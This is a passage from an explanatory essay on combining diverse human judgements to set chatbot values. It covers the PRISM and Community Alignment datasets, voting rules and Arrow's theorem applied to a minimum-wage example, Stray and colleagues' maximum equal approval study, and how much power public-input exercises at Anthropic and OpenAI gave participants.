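Other projects collect people's judgements without deciding how to combine them. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), a team led from the University of Oxford recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The researchers asked each person to hold two conversations about their values, two about something controversial in their community, and two about anything. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

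Participants also rated how important various qualities were in a chatbot. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100. Reflecting the user's values averaged only 54, and ratings varied widely. People therefore disagree about both whether a chatbot should reflect their values and which values it should have.

Kirk and colleagues published each rating with a profile of the person who gave it, so developers can test how different ways of choosing and weighting people would change the result, though nothing obliges them to. The sample includes groups meant to represent the British and American populations, but overall it leans towards White, Western and educated people, and everyone in it speaks English.

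Meta's Community Alignment dataset, with annotators in five countries, addresses the problem that people cannot show they would have preferred something else when all the answers on offer are similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the paper that introduced the dataset, presents evidence that ordinary methods of collecting preferences miss some of them. It does not recommend that models satisfy every preference they can learn.

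Neither Meta's dataset nor PRISM can show which political answers opposing sides would both accept. According to *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Meta's dataset has no political prompts, and PRISM doesn't record where people stand on particular issues.

### One set of votes, three winners

Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers who train on conflicting judgements are already making such decisions and should choose the method deliberately. The paper gives an example with 23 voters and three options, applied here to three answers about the minimum wage: one arguing for a raise, one against, and one setting out both sides.

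| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | For | Against | Both sides |
| 4 | For | Both sides | Against |
| 9 | Against | Both sides | For |
| 4 | Both sides | For | Against |
| 2 | Both sides | Against | For |

The Borda count, which ordinary reward models approximate, gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. The two-sided answer wins with 25 points, followed by the argument against a raise with 24 and the argument in favour with 20.

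Instant runoff first removes the two-sided answer, which has the fewest first choices, and the argument for a raise then beats the argument against it by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the answers two at a time. Majorities prefer "for" to "against", "against" to "both sides", and "both sides" to "for". To break this cycle, the method drops the narrowest majority, the 12 to 11 vote, and the argument against a raise wins. Both rules are defensible, but the choice between them determines which side the chatbot takes on this question.

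In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can avoid all such problems. Suppose there are at least three options, and the method must produce a consistent collective ranking whatever people's individual rankings are. If everyone prefers A to B, the method must rank A above B, and its ranking of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow showed that only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always decide, meets all these conditions.

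Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a developer has to relax the last condition, so people's views of a third answer will sometimes affect the choice between two others. But the theorem doesn't imply that every result is arbitrary. In the example, four voters rank the two-sided answer last, perhaps because they want a chatbot to take a clear position. Without them, all three rules choose the two-sided answer. Arrow's theorem covers only rankings, so it doesn't rule out methods that use scores like PRISM's, although one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 90.

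### Proposals for combining judgements

Conitzer and colleagues propose several changes to training. Jurors could each rank the same set of answers, and the developer would use a stated voting rule to combine their rankings before training the reward model. A developer could also predict different people's ratings, as jury learning does, and combine the predictions for a simulated population that matches the real one. Or it could choose several winning answers and merge them into one reply that lists the typical views, which would suit contested topics.

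The rule for combining ratings also affects whether people have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose two raters give an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. The average is 5, but the third rater can lower it to 4 by giving a 0. The median is 6 either way.

Near-copies of an answer can also change the result of a vote. If 52 percent of people prefer a two-sided answer and 48 percent prefer an argument for a raise, the two-sided answer wins a simple vote. But if there is a second two-sided answer with slightly different wording, the 52 percent may split 26 to 26, and the argument wins. Language models produce such copies constantly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary reward models are also sensitive to near-copies, though in a different way, and describes a correction that gives less weight to answers with many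 close neighbours. Someone must then define "close". Two answers that differ only in using "undocumented immigrant" or "illegal alien" have nearly the same wording, but many readers would consider them politically far apart.

Halpern and colleagues also discuss maximal lotteries, which respond to a cycle by choosing answers at random, with carefully set probabilities, rather than picking a single winner. For the 23 voters, the model would argue against a raise 64 percent of the time, argue for one 27 percent of the time, and give both sides 9 percent of the time. No other mixture would beat this one in a majority comparison. But a method that treats voters fairly can still make a poor chatbot, since a user who asked once would usually get only one side's case.

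Better voting rules cannot correct every fault in training. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model with limited capacity can score answer B above answer A even if every rater preferred A, because the same weights have to fit all the other comparisons.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray's maximum equal approval measures approval separately on each side of an issue instead of pooling all voters. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' approval of an answer. Stray and colleagues first discard any answer if another has higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other. From the rest, they choose the answer with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|.

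Suppose 80 percent of one side and 40 percent of the other approve of one answer, while 60 percent of each side approve of a second. A rule that picks the answer with the smallest approval gap chooses the second. It would still choose the second over a third answer with 90 and 58 percent approval, although switching to the third would gain 30 points on one side and lose only 2 on the other. Anthropic's formula multiplies the two approval rates, so it would choose the third, which scores 0.90 × 0.58, or 0.52, while the second scores 0.60 × 0.60, or 0.36. Stray and colleagues defend equal approval on the grounds that neutrality serves to keep both sides trusting the same source, and a side that sees the other getting a better deal may leave.

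The researchers tested the idea on 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, including the minimum wage. They took 200 questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry, and collected 1,600 answers from five companies' models. Participants gave their own position on an issue, read an answer without knowing which model wrote it, and rated how much they approved of it. On the resulting scale, 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree".

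| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT 5.4, told to give one paragraph to each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The two sides approved of Grok's answers almost equally, but on most issues another answer pleased both sides more. The answer with a paragraph for each side met the standard on 12 of the 20 issues. On average, people's approval of it was less than 10 percent below their approval of an answer written for their own side, but for conservatives on abortion the gap was 26 percent. One participant wrote "There are not two sides of this coin" when rejecting the balanced answer on school vouchers.

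These results give some support to the balanced defaults that OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen. But 0.68 is lukewarm approval, and each participant read only one answer per issue. The study doesn't show whether people would still choose a balanced chatbot after months of using one that agreed with them.

### When one side is wrong, or there are three

Stray and colleagues limited the study to disputes over values. Their standard can go wrong on a factual question, such as whether childhood vaccines cause autism. Suppose an answer reporting that large studies found no link wins approval from 95 percent of people who trust vaccines and 20 percent of people who blame them for autism. A vague answer saying that experts and parents disagree wins approval from 50 percent of each group. The vague answer meets the standard of maximum equal approval, although it is misleading.

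Stray and colleagues expect people to disapprove of misleading answers, which would push models towards the facts, but that may not be enough. If approval of the vague answer fell to 30 percent among people who trust vaccines and rose to 60 percent among the others, the gap between the two groups would still be only 30 points, compared with 75 for the accurate answer. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that this is an open empirical question.

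The standard works better if a developer first rules out inaccurate answers. An accurate reply that also explains why parents worry might get 85 and 40 percent approval. It would beat the blunter accurate reply, so maximum equal approval would improve the tone without changing the facts.

Abortion shows the difficulty with issues that have more than two sides. The study divided people into those who want it legal in all or most cases and those who want it illegal in all or most. In a hypothetical population, three equal groups want it legal throughout pregnancy, legal only in the early months, or banned. One answer presents only the two extremes and gets 72, 42 and 72 percent approval from the three groups, in that order. Another covers all three positions and gets 60 percent from each. If researchers split the middle group evenly between two sides, the first answer gets 62 percent from both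 and wins. If they count three sides, the second answer wins.

Stray and colleagues suggest using survey data to identify the sides. Their suggested method, proportionally representative clustering, guarantees that if a researcher allows k sides, any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population will be represented. A group that makes up 10 percent of the population is therefore guaranteed a place only if the researcher allows at least ten sides, and an answer covering that many would be very long. The result also depends on which population the researcher surveys, since a position that is marginal in one country may be government policy in another.

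### How much power the public had

| Exercise | Who wrote what people judged | Who could act on the result | Who was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Mostly participants, subject to the organisers' deletions | Anthropic | People outside the United States or unfamiliar with generative AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI | People in most countries, and those who don't read English |
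| PRISM | Participants wrote the prompts, models the answers | Any developer | People who don't speak English |
| Stray and colleagues, 2026 | Reddit users wrote the prompts, models the answers | Any developer | People outside the United States |

Anthropic's participants had the most influence over the agenda because they could propose rules that the company had not considered. OpenAI's participants could object only to behaviour that came up in the prompts the company gave them, and it did not show them the final edits to check that it had understood their views. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in its hierarchy, so the public has the least influence over the strictest rules.

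Both companies could ignore the results, since neither had promised to adopt proposals that reached a certain level of support. The participants were therefore closer to a focus group than an electorate. A company could give participants more power while keeping the final decision by setting such a threshold beforehand and publishing its reasons whenever it overrode the result.

The international samples were also small. A third of OpenAI's participants were in the United States, and the other 18 countries averaged about 37 people each. Samples of that size can turn up an objection nobody at the company had thought of, but they are far too small to establish what Kenyans or Chileans want from a chatbot.

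### Leaving it to companies or users

There is a reasonable case for letting companies decide. Participants in OpenAI's study judged answers one at a time, without weighing one principle against another, while the company has to write rules that work together across hundreds of millions of conversations. A thousand survey participants have no democratic mandate either, and nobody can hold them responsible if their rules cause harm, whereas a company can be sued, criticised or abandoned by its customers. But customers can punish a political slant only if they notice it and a competitor offers something better.

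One argument for letting users choose a chatbot's values is that no default will suit everyone. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, wrote about the company's image generator that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*). By the same reasoning, a socialist and a libertarian could each choose a chatbot that argues from their own principles, without first having to win a vote. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of friends who split up and go to different restaurants.

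They also point out that the comparison has limits, since splitting up can divide people unnecessarily and some decisions, such as which system a national government uses, apply to everyone. OpenAI itself notes that defaults are powerful. Users who never open the settings will get the company's choice, so leaving politics to users still requires someone to decide how the chatbot behaves by default.
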